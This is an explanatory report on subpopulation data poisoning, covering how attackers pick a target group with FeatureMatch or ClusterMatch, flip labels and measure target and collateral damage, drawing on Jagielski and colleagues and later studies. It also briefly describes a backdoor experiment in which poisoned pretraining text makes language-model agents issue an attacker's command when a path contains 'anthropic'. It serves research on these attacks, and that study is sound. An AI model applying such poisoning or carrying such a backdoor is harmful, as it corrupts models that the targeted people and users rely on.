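# Subpopulation poisoning attacks: corrupting training data to make a model fail on a chosen group of inputs

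## What a subpopulation poisoning attack is

A subpopulation poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model's training data so that the model fails on one chosen kind of input and works almost as before on everything else. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested this on a standard task, predicting from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They targeted Black women with a high-school education. For every genuine record of such a woman in the training data, they added two more with the wrong income label. Training on the extra records reduced the model's accuracy on these women from 91.4% to 76.7%. The researchers did not tamper with the model itself, and the records it misclassified were ordinary ones.

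A subpopulation, or group for short, is a set of natural inputs that share features or lie close together by some measure of distance. Poison points are the examples that the attacker adds or relabels. The poisoned model is trained with these points, and the clean model is trained without them.

### How a classifier learns, and from whom

The income model is a classifier, a function that takes a description of something (here a person's age, job, race and so on) and returns one class from a fixed list. To build a classifier, developers collect a training set *D* of examples *x*, each with a correct answer, or label, *y*. They then run an algorithm that looks for a function that reproduces the labels. The function contains adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. The small network for the income task has a few hundred parameters, and the largest image model that Jagielski and colleagues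 attacked has 134 million.

The algorithm needs a score for how wrong the current parameters are, and this score is the loss. A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. It is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit when the model is confidently wrong. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a random batch of examples *B*, computes the direction in which the loss ℓ rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

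$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(X_B, Y_B, \theta_{old})$$

The learning rate η sets the step size. The formula treats true and false labels the same way. If an attacker adds a set of poison points *D*ₚ to the training set *D*, the same procedure lowers the combined loss on *D* and *D*ₚ, and fitting the false labels helps lower it.

A flexible model can memorize its training examples, so a low training loss is little evidence that it will do well on new inputs. Developers therefore report test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model gets right. This is an average over all kinds of input, so a failure within one small group barely changes it.

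Attackers can reach training sets because developers rarely produce all their own data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android phones. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a few Reddit accounts or a few phones would have been enough to insert malicious data. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of spam filters, which learn from messages that spammers themselves send. A malicious edit to Wikipedia made just before one of the site's periodic snapshots stays in that snapshot even after a moderator reverts it. Attackers can also buy expired web domains that a dataset may still point to. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, cites Carlini and colleagues'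 finding that a buyer of such domains could have controlled 0.01% of web-scale datasets such as LAION-400M.

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes some. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. This last case is the closest to a subpopulation attack because it targeted one family of programs, not the classifier as a whole.

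### Between one input and all inputs

Researchers classify poisoning attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An availability attack, sometimes called indiscriminate or untargeted, aims to make the model wrong as often as possible on all inputs. A targeted attack aims to make it wrong on one or a few specific inputs that the attacker knows in advance. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) observe in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* that most research has focused on these two extremes. A subpopulation attack falls between them and aims to make the model fail on a chosen group of inputs.

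The filter function *F* defines the target group by returning 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. An attack is targeted if *F* returns 1 for a single input, and an availability attack if it returns 1 for every input. A subpopulation attack falls between these extremes. In an example from *(A)iSpy* (2026), the target group is green cars, and the attacker wants a model to label them as birds while still labelling everything else correctly. The attacker can define *F* using recorded features (FeatureMatch) or by clustering similar inputs (ClusterMatch). The model need not receive the features that *F* uses. For example, an attacker may define a group by race and age in a collection of photographs when the model receives only the pixels.

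Attacking a small group differs sharply from attacking specific inputs. A targeted attacker knows the exact inputs, whereas a group attacker aims at a distribution from which new inputs will keep arriving. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction, which matters more than the number of inputs. An attack on thirty particular photographs of green cars is a targeted attack, and remains one however many photographs are added, unless it also works on green cars that the attacker has never seen.

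Backdoor attacks do not lie on this dial, because they teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker must then get into an input at test time. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text that language models first learn from. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a file path contained the string "anthropic", the agent based on the largest model produced the attackers' command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. The researchers recorded no false activations on ordinary requests. The border with group attacks is not perfectly sharp, since a folder can be named "anthropic" without an attacker's help. But an attacker typically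 has to insert the trigger, while a group attack requires no action at test time.

| Attack | Inputs that should fail | Does the attacker need the exact inputs beforehand? | Does the attacker alter inputs at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One input or a short list | Yes | No |
| Subpopulation | Members of a natural group, including unseen ones | No | No |
| Availability | As many inputs as possible | No | No |
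| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | No | Yes |

### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues define the attack as a pair, a set of poison points *D*ₚ and a filter function *F*, and judge it by two numbers. Let *f* be the clean model, which the learning algorithm returns when it trains on *D*, and let *f*ₚ be the poisoned model, which it returns when it trains on *D* and *D*ₚ together. Pr stands for the probability of an event when one draws an input *x* and its label *y* from the true data distribution, and the vertical bar means "given that". Target damage is then

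$$\text{Target}(F, D_p) = \Pr[f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1] - \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1]$$

and collateral damage is the same quantity outside the group:

$$\text{Collat}(F, D_p) = \Pr[f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0] - \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0]$$

Target damage and collateral damage are each the poisoned model's error rate minus the clean model's, the first measured inside the chosen group and the second outside it. Among the women of the opening case, the error rate rose from 8.6% to 23.3%, so the target damage was 14.7 percentage points. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage, using few poison points. Because both measures are differences, mistakes that the clean model already made do not count, and collateral damage can be negative. In one test on film reviews, the poisoned models did better outside the group by 0.29 percentage points on average. The definition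 counts any wrong answer as a success, but Jagielski and colleagues note that one can easily change it to require a particular wrong answer, as in the case of the green cars and the birds.

Both formulas refer to the whole distribution, which nobody can observe, so in practice the experimenter estimates target damage and collateral damage on test points that neither the model nor the attacker has seen. For target damage, testing on unseen points distinguishes a group attack from a targeted one. Earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked a specific set of green car images but never checked the result on other green cars, so it left open whether the model made errors on green cars in general or only on those images. For collateral damage, unseen points matter because a model that has memorized its training examples will still get most of them right after an attack, so a measurement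 on those examples could miss harm to new inputs.

This method gives noisy results for small groups because they have few members in the test set. If a group has only five, its measured target damage can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. When Jagielski and colleagues divided the data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no test members. A high figure for the single worst-hit group is therefore less reliable than an average over several groups.

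Rose and colleagues instead fix a threshold, such as the model misclassifying at least half of the group, and look for the smallest set of poison points that reaches it. Their definition is useful for comparing how vulnerable different groups are, and the original for finding how much harm a given amount of poison does.

### The poisoning rate

The poisoning rate α is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points in the target group. If the group has 50 clean points and α = 2, the attacker adds 100 poison points, and two thirds of the group's examples then carry the wrong label. In a training set of 25,000 examples, the size that Jagielski and colleagues used for the image dataset CIFAR-10, those 100 points equal only 0.4% of the clean data. This percentage is α multiplied by the group share γ, the fraction of all data that belongs to the group, which is 0.2%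 here.

So α can be large even when the attack poisons only a small share of the training data, provided that the group is small. In 2020 this was an advantage over availability and backdoor attacks, which then assumed control of 10% or 20% of the training data. The contrast with backdoor attacks no longer holds up well, as the 0.1% in the language-model experiment shows.

### What the attacker knows and can do

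A threat model is the set of powers an attacker is assumed to have. In Jagielski and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can only add points to the training set, and only a small number. The attacker cannot see the victim's training data or the model's parameters, or alter inputs at test time. The attacker does have an auxiliary dataset, which is a separate sample from the same distribution as the training data, and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The attacker also knows the loss function and the architecture (the layout of the network), though the attack still worked, less well, in an experiment where the attacker didn't know the architecture. In their lecture notes, *Poisoning attacks*, Severi and Oprea (2021) call this a gray-box setting, meaning that the attacker knows more than the public but less than the developer.

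Two of these assumptions favor the attacker more than they appear to. The experimenters created the auxiliary dataset by splitting a standard dataset in half, so the attacker's data matched the victim's almost perfectly and was just as large. A real attacker would have to use the most similar public data available. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a good generative model might supply the data instead, but they did not test this. The attacker also chooses the labels of the poison points, which is realistic when labels arrive with the data, as when users mark their own mail as spam. If the developer instead pays someone else to label everything afterwards, the attacker would need a clean-label attack, which alters the examples but leaves their labels correct.

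Later papers change these assumptions. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the attacker adds no points and instead relabels a fraction α/(1+α) of the group's existing members. With 50 points and α = 2, this leaves about 33 false labels and 17 true ones, whereas the original attacker would leave all 50 true labels in place, so results at the same α are not strictly comparable between the two set-ups. Suya and colleagues still let the attacker only add points, but these can have any features and labels, and the attacker fully knows the training data and training process. They concede that this may be unrealistic but defend it as a way to study the worst case. They also note that changing or removing existing points typically requires administrative access to the system, which makes the relabelling attack less realistic unless the attacker is one of the people labelling the data. The attacker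 in *Adversarial Bias* (2025), a paper on making models less fair, also has access to the training dataset.

### Where the idea comes from and how NIST files it

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short paper by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea for a workshop at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, introduced the idea. It argued that when a dataset is large and diverse, a sufficiently complex model's performance on one group can become uncorrelated with its performance on another, so an attacker could damage one without affecting the other. Fairness research had shown such gaps between groups, and the authors expected them in finance too, because consumers behave so differently from one another. The paper already contains the filter function, both damage formulas, FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch. Its attacker knows less than the later one and has no information about the learning algorithm. The evidence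 was thin, because the experiments used only one dataset (the same income task) and one network with ten hidden units. In the most extreme case, 78 poison points reduced accuracy on a group from 100% to 7.74%.

The longer paper with the same title, which came out in 2020 and was published at the ACM CCS security conference in 2021, keeps the definition almost word for word. It adds experiments on image and text models with up to 134 million parameters, stronger ways of making poison points, tests of existing defences, and a proof that some learners cannot be defended. Most later work cites this version, although Rose and colleagues credit both.

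NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no separate entry for the attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe it under targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which belongs to the integrity violations, attacks that make a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. Availability breakdowns, which disrupt other people's use of the system, form a separate branch. The placement makes sense because a poisoned model still serves most of its users well, but it loses the halfway position that the original definition stressed. It also fits poorly with the entry's description of targeted poisoning as a change to a small number of chosen samples, so Vassilev and colleagues add that the subpopulation attack "generalizes to all samples in a subpopulation". Oprea is an author of the taxonomy and of both attack papers, so this reading comes partly from a researcher who worked on the attack. Still, "all" is too strong, because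 no group in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues fell to 0% accuracy, even at α = 2.

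## How the attacker chooses the group

An attacker who wants little collateral damage needs a group that the model can get wrong without getting other inputs wrong too. For example, a model's only rule might be to predict a high income for everybody with more than 12 years of schooling. If the attacker raises the cut-off to 13, the model changes its answer only for people with exactly 13 years. People with 16 years are a bad target, because a cut-off that excludes them also excludes everybody with 13, 14 or 15. A more flexible model could learn "16 years" as an exception, which would make those people a usable target.

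Jagielski and colleagues illustrated this in their 2019 workshop paper with a drawing of points that a straight line divides into two classes, with two groups circled. A straight line can misclassify the first group without changing any other prediction, but misclassifying the second would change the predictions for a significant fraction of the other points. In their simplest attack, the false labels cause the target damage, and only the choice of filter function keeps the collateral damage low. Rose and colleagues explain this in terms of resistance, saying that the attack is easy when the clean points outside the group do not counteract the poisoned ones.

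### FeatureMatch

FeatureMatch suits an attacker who already knows whom to harm. It requires an auxiliary dataset with annotations, meaning recorded facts about each example, such as a person's race or age. The attacker picks the features that matter and lists the accepted values for each. The filter function then returns 1 only for examples that match on every chosen feature. If *S* is the set of chosen features and *V*ᵢ the set of accepted values for feature *i*, then

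$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \in V_i \text{ for every } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A filter for Black men, for instance, accepts only "Black" under race and only "male" under gender, so a white man passes the gender test but fails the race test and gets a 0. Because *V*ᵢ is a set, it can also hold a range, such as all ages from 30 to 45. The attacker runs the filter over the auxiliary dataset and uses the matching examples to make the poison points.

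In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues matched on education, race and gender in UCI Adult, the census dataset behind the income task. They formed every combination that occurred in the auxiliary data, then discarded groups with fewer than 10 members, which were too small to draw conclusions from, and groups with more than 100, which would have required a more noticeable amount of poison. This left 35 groups. Gupta and colleagues used the same features but kept every group with at least 100 training points, 63 in all, so their results include much larger groups.

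Each added feature multiplies the number of possible groups and leaves fewer examples in each. Gupta and colleagues divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by five yes-or-no attributes: dark hair, young, pale skin, beard and chubby. These allow 2⁵ = 32 groups, but only nine had at least 100 training images and 10 test images. The smallest of the nine had 226 training images and the largest had 60,026. An attacker targeting a very specific victim may therefore find hardly any examples to work with.

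The earlier example of photographs grouped by race and age comes from UTKFace, a collection of faces annotated with gender, age and race. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on it to predict gender, and their filter combined race with one of four age bands (15 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 60, and over 60). The attack worked even though the networks received only pixels, and the researchers infer that the model learns these demographic features by itself. But in this test they trained only the network's last layer on faces. The other layers came unchanged from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, so the features from those layers must already have contained traces of race and age.

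Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a model separates a group less well when the group's defining features are implicit. For groups that made up about 3% of the training set, target damage reached 80% on UCI Adult, where the defining features are inputs. It reached around 35% on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which a few specific words mark the group, and around 25% on CelebA, where the model has to infer hair colour or age from the picture. This ordering fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because the three datasets also differ in task, size and type of model.

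FeatureMatch does not work on data without suitable annotations. Each CIFAR-10 image, for example, has one of ten class labels but no annotations for colour, viewpoint or background.

### ClusterMatch

ClusterMatch sorts the auxiliary examples into clusters of similar ones, and the attacker targets one cluster, hoping that the model can learn it separately from the rest. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues clustered people in the income data by the 57 numbers that described each person. For images, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. A photograph of a car can be far, by that measure, from the same photograph shifted slightly to the left. The 2020 version therefore measures similarity using a neural network's internal representations.

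1. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the auxiliary dataset.
2. A network transforms an image layer by layer, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its representation of the image. The attacker runs every auxiliary image through the surrogate and records the output of one layer. Images that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these lists vary most. The attacker keeps the first ten, which leaves ten numbers per image.
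4. The *k*-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two operations until no image changes cluster.
5. The attacker picks one cluster, *t*, as the target.

A new input goes through the same surrogate and the same projection, and it belongs to the group if the nearest centre is the target's. With *g*(*x*) for the surrogate's representation, *P* for the PCA projection and *c*ⱼ for the centres,

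$$F(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad t = \arg\min_j \lVert P(g(x)) - c_j \rVert, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the projection leaves two numbers per image instead of ten, and there are five auxiliary images: A at (1, 1), B at (1, 3), C at (4, 2), D at (10, 1) and E at (10, 3). The attacker asks for two clusters, and the algorithm happens to start with its centres on A and C. B is 2 away from A and about 3.2 from C, so it joins A, while D and E join C. The centres move to the averages of their clusters, (1, 2) and (8, 2). C is now 3 away from the first centre and 4 from the second, so it switches to the first cluster. The centres move to (2, 2) and (10, 2). No more images switch, so the algorithm stops with A, B and C in one cluster and D and E in the other.

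If the attacker targets the second cluster, *F* returns 1 for D and E. It also returns 1 for a new image at (8, 3), which is about 2.2 from the second centre and 6.1 from the first. It returns 0 for an image at (5, 0). Because *k*-means assigns every image to the cluster with the nearest centre, an image at (6.1, 2) also counts as a member. It is 3.9 from the second centre and 4.1 from the first, although it resembles none of the original five images. Clusters can therefore have members at their edges that look little like the rest.

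With 100 clusters, the attacker has 100 filter functions to choose from. Jagielski and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to disrupt a self-driving car's recognition of street signs and uses clustering to find the signs that are easiest to attack. Finding the easiest cluster in advance is difficult. In their experiments, they attacked the clusters first and then ranked them by the damage on test data, and most of their published figures are averages over the one, five or ten worst-hit clusters. A real attacker could test the attack on the auxiliary data, but would have to train a model for every candidate cluster. An attacker who chose a cluster without testing should expect less damage than Jagielski and colleagues reported.

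### Which layer, and how many clusters

Jagielski and colleagues tested which representation gives the best clusters for attacking a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They made 100 clusters from the raw pixels and 100 from each of several layers, projecting the data to ten dimensions each time, and attacked the clusters with false labels. The last-layer results equal those in their main experiment at α = 1, so the poisoning rate here was probably also α = 1.

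| What the attacker clustered | Target damage, five worst-hit clusters | Target damage, ten worst-hit clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Layer 1 | 29.0% | 25.7% |
| Layer 2 | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Layer 3 | 30.5% | 28.3% |
| Layer 4 (last) | 32.7% | 29.7% |

They describe the rise as monotonic and conclude that the more useful a representation is to the model, the easier its clusters are to attack. The rise is monotonic for the ten worst-hit clusters. For the five worst-hit, there is a slight dip at layer 3, and about three quarters of the total gain comes from the first step, from pixels to layer 1. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for clustering on learned features than for using any particular layer. They used the last layer in their later experiments.

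Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters, found no significant difference in the results, and settled on 100. The number of clusters does change how many inputs the attack affects. With 50 clusters, an average cluster holds 2% of the data, so a target damage of 30 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points, which a careful developer might notice. With 400 clusters, the same target damage lowers overall accuracy by under 0.08 points and is nearly invisible, but it harms only an eighth as many inputs.

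### Clusters from a different network

In the layer test, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture. They made clusters from the representations of one image network, ResNet-50, and used them to attack another, VGG-16, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. At poisoning rates (α) of 0.5, 1 and 2, target damage averaged 15.9%, 15.7% and 16.1% over the five worst-hit clusters. With clusters made from VGG-16 representations, the averages were 29.4%, 61.6% and 62.7%. Using the wrong network therefore reduced the damage by about three quarters at α = 1.

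Oddly, four times as much poison made almost no difference, and the worst cluster fared only slightly worse than the ten worst on average (16.1% against 15.5% at α = 1). Jagielski and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that clusters that are compact in ResNet-50 cut across the groups that VGG-16 can separate, so true labels nearby counteract the false labels in a cluster.

They conclude that knowing the architecture is helpful but not necessary. That is fair if 16% damage to the target group, with collateral damage below about 2%, is enough for the attacker. But the evidence comes from one pair of networks on one dataset, and another comparison seems to weaken it further. Attacks that clustered raw pixels, which requires no knowledge of any network, caused 18.7% damage in the small convolutional network. The two figures come from different victim models, so they aren't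 strictly comparable, but they give no sign that another network's representations work better than raw pixels.

The attacker therefore needs to know the type of network to achieve the larger figures. Where developers build on a handful of public pretrained networks, the attacker can guess. FeatureMatch avoids the problem because it uses no network, and the 2019 version of ClusterMatch avoided it too.

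### What a cluster means to a person

Jagielski and colleagues printed six of the clusters that ClusterMatch found in UTKFace. One consists mostly of older white men, with a few exceptions, and another mostly of older women. A third contains mainly bearded men and men with darker skin, and possibly some white men in dim surroundings. If so, the surrogate's representation mixes skin colour with lighting, which a person defining a group would be unlikely to do. These descriptions are impressions from the pictures. An exact count of who is in each cluster, using UTKFace's own annotations, would better show how far the clusters follow race and age.

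An attacker who wanted to harm older white men could use the first cluster, but would miss those in other clusters and hit some people who are neither old nor white. Suya and colleagues, who divided the income data into 20 clusters, call such groups "rather arbitrary" and think a real attacker would more likely select people by demographic characteristics. They still used clusters because it simplified the analysis. They kept only the low-income members of each cluster and attacked the three clusters on which the clean model was most accurate. Its accuracy on these was 100%, so the attack caused every error on them afterwards. Rose and colleagues used clusters in their artificial data because they wanted to study groups that varied widely in size and position, though these groups had no natural meaning.

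FeatureMatch lets the attacker target the people they mean to harm, but ClusterMatch nearly always does more damage, and in the 2019 tests it often did twice as much. Gupta and colleagues chose annotated groups for their experiments because these match real attackers' aims better. Part of ClusterMatch's lead on UTKFace may come from comparing the worst five groups under each method. Five racial categories and four age bands give at most 20 feature groups, while ClusterMatch had 100 clusters, and the worst five of 100 will tend to look worse than the worst five of 20 even if both kinds of group are equally vulnerable. The 2019 tests on income data used nearly equal numbers, 35 feature groups and 31 clusters, and ClusterMatch still did much more damage, so its advantage there is probably real.

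Jagielski and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which the attacker makes the clusters first and then looks for one that both serves their purpose and is easy to attack. Whether such a cluster exists depends on the data.

### Groups picked by hand

Before 2019, researchers had already attacked groups that they picked by eye. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) searched CIFAR-10 for cars with an unusual feature and found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls. They tried to make a model label these cars as birds. The model was trained by federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker was a participant who submitted a manipulated copy. Right after the attack, the shared model labelled almost 100%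 of the test images from the chosen group as birds. The attack worked better for the striped walls than for the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars are closer to the other participants' images, whose correct labels then overwrite the false ones. This is the same problem of separating the group from the rest of the data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their attack on 27 images of green cars and tested it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the remaining three. The test shows that the error extended beyond the exact training images, but three images are far too few to show that it extended to green cars in general. The set-up also made the attack easier because the attacker held all the training images with the chosen feature. There were therefore no correctly labelled green cars to counteract the poisoned ones, whereas a subpopulation attack in the later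 sense has to overcome the group's true labels.

Attacks on hand-picked groups can still be tested properly. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, chose groups such as one car seen from many viewpoints and one species of bird. Their attacker prepares the poison with a sample of the group and aims at members outside the sample. The attacker alters about 1% of the training images, with changes too small to see, and leaves their correct labels in place. Witches' Brew, an existing single-target method, succeeded on 39% of the images of a bird species. The new method, which uses several targets, beat Witches' Brew by about 21% in success rate, averaged over four models and two datasets.

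Chen and colleagues also object to the size of some groups in earlier work. The largest group that Gupta and colleagues formed in CelebA has 60,026 of the 162,770 training images, more than a third, and no attacker could ruin the model's performance on it without visibly lowering overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues keep their own groups narrow because their attack relies on the members resembling one another. To find a narrow group in a large collection without annotations, an attacker can train a small detector instead of searching by eye. *(A)iSpy* describes training one to tell green cars from everything else, which amounts to learning the filter function from examples.

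## Attacks that only flip labels

Once the attacker has a filter function, the simplest way to make poison points is label flipping, which means copying genuine members of the group and giving the copies a wrong label. The attacker never alters an input, so the same method works on census records, film reviews and photographs.

### Making the poison points

Suppose the target group has *m* clean points in the training set. In the 2020 version of the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker takes four steps:

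1. Run the filter function over the auxiliary dataset and keep every example for which it returns 1.
2. Draw α*m* of these examples at random.
3. Choose one wrong label and give it to all of them.
4. Add them to the training data.

A real attacker can't see the training set and has to estimate *m*, for instance by counting the group's members in an auxiliary dataset of similar size. In their 2019 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues counted the members in the training set itself to compare groups at the same α.

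In step 3 the attacker picks the label with the highest loss, which under cross-entropy is the class to which a clean model assigns the lowest probability. Suppose the model assigns a cluster of horses a probability of 4% for "deer" and 0.01% for "truck". The loss is about 3.2 for "deer" and 9.2 for "truck", so the attacker labels the horses as trucks. When there are only two classes, the attacker can only switch to the other label.

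The 2019 version instead gave each copied example the opposite of its own label, and repeated examples when the auxiliary data ran short. The two versions differ when a group has mixed labels. For example, suppose a group has 50 people, 40 with a low income and 10 with a high one. If every poison point is labeled "high income", the training set holds 40 low labels and 10 + 50α high ones for this group, so the high labels outnumber the low ones once α exceeds 0.6. If the attacker inverts each person's own label, some poison points are labeled "low income", and the high labels outnumber the low ones only once α exceeds 1. In general, if a fraction *q* of the clean labels agree with the majority, an attacker who gives every poison point the same wrong label needs α to exceed 2*q* − 1, which equals 1 when all members of the group share one label.

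### Why the damage stays inside the group

Nothing in the four steps protects inputs outside the group. That depends on whether the model can recognise the group's members, as a standard identity of probability theory shows. Let *a* stand for the group that an input *x* belongs to. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(y \mid x, a)\; p(a \mid x)$$

The probability of a label for an input *x* is an average of the label probabilities in each group, weighted by how likely *x* is to belong to that group. If the input shows which group it belongs to, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the model can learn the false labels for that group and the true labels everywhere else. If the input gives no information about its group, each weight is the group's share of the data, as Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, and every group gets the same blend.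 When a group with a 1% share is poisoned at α = 2, two thirds of its labels are false. A model that can recognise the group's members can learn those false labels, but for a model that can't, they are spread over all the data and make up only about 2% of it, too few to change most predictions.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this reasoning on models that detect disease. They relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, and did this for eleven combinations of a dataset and an attribute such as age or sex. To measure how recognisable the groups were, they trained separate classifiers to predict the group and computed their AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the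 AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, and the other group was mostly unaffected.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because every combination above 0.9 involved chest X-rays and every one below involved skin or retinal photographs. Another difference between these kinds of data could be responsible. Jones and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by freezing the trained disease models and retraining only the last layer to predict the patient's group. Models trained on the false labels had encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. Training on false labels confined to one group therefore seems to make the model learn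 to recognise that group, since doing so lowers the training loss.

Flipping labels without a filter is much less efficient. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reduced a logistic regression model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. These losses were modest for so many changed labels, and they showed up in the ordinary accuracy figure.

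### Adding copies or relabelling the originals

Gupta and colleagues relabel existing members instead of adding copies, but they also end up with α false labels for each true one. With 60 members who share one true label and α = 2, the original attack produces 120 false labels against 60 true ones, a surplus of 60, while relabelling produces 40 against 20, a surplus of 20. A learner that takes a majority vote within the group would make the same prediction in both cases. But most models share parameters between groups, so true labels elsewhere also influence the prediction, and the larger surplus should do more harm.

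Relabelling requires access to the labels, which is plausible in radiology, where software often generates them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. The researchers relabelled between 5% and 100% of the positive images as negative, in one group at a time, then measured how many sick patients the model missed. For patients under 20, the miss rate was below the overall rate when half of the positive images were relabelled and above it when three quarters were. In this report's notation, these fractions correspond to α = 1 and α = 3 among the sick patients.

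Kulkarni and colleagues' attacks sometimes harmed groups they didn't target. The researchers scored each group by how fast its miss rate rose relative to the overall rate as they added false labels. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 gave that group a score of 2.54, but also gave patients aged 40 to 60 a score of 1.74. An attack on female patients under 20 gave them a score of −0.18 and male patients of the same age a score of 1.99, so it mainly harmed patients it didn't target. If the model couldn't tell the sexes apart at that age, the attack should have harmed both groups. The female patients' low score may be noise, since the test set held only 137 of their X-rays.

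### Results on smaller models

Jagielski and colleagues ran the adding attack on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Training / auxiliary / test examples | Smaller model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Income above $50,000? | 48,843 in all | Network with 10 hidden units | 83.7% |
| UTKFace | Gender from a photograph | 7,000 / 7,000 / 6,054 | VGG-16, only the last layer trained | 84.6% |
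| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 12,500 / 12,500 / 25,000 | BERT, only the last block and the classifier trained | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Which of 10 kinds of object? | 25,000 / 25,000 / 10,000 | Small convolutional network | 80.3% |

VGG-16 and BERT are public networks already trained on large collections of images and text, respectively. The models for UCI Adult and CIFAR-10 were trained from scratch. Each cell below gives the target damage in percentage points for the worst-hit group, then the averages over the worst five and worst ten groups.

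| Dataset and choice of groups | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, FeatureMatch | 31.1 / 14.3 / 10.3 | 46.7 / 21.0 / 14.8 | 25.0 / 19.5 / 16.0 |
| UCI Adult, ClusterMatch | 33.3 / 19.1 / 12.1 | 37.5 / 34.3 / 24.0 | 66.7 / 36.7 / 22.4 |
| UTKFace, FeatureMatch | 40.0 / 9.4 / 5.4 | 40.0 / 14.0 / 8.6 | 40.0 / 19.2 / 14.4 |
| UTKFace, ClusterMatch | 22.2 / 9.4 / 7.3 | 22.2 / 13.2 / 12.8 | 55.6 / 33.5 / 29.4 |
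| IMDB, ClusterMatch | 3.8 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 2.9 / 1.8 | 20.3 / 6.1 / 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ClusterMatch | 23.6 / 16.3 / 13.6 | 34.8 / 32.7 / 29.7 | 53.5 / 48.0 / 41.8 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most consistent. Damage rises with α in every column, and at α = 1 the ten worst-hit clusters are damaged nearly as much as the single worst. The five worst-hit clusters had about 121 training images each, so α = 0.5 means about 60 poison points. For comparison, targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch needed on the order of 50 points to change the prediction for a single image.

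ClusterMatch's lead over FeatureMatch depends on the amount of poison. On UTKFace, both average 9.4 points over the worst five groups at α = 0.5, FeatureMatch is slightly ahead at α = 1, and ClusterMatch is far ahead only at α = 2. The tie at α = 0.5 is misleading because a single group accounts for 40 of FeatureMatch's 47 total points. Excluding the worst group for each method, the remaining four average less than 2 points under FeatureMatch and about 6 under ClusterMatch.

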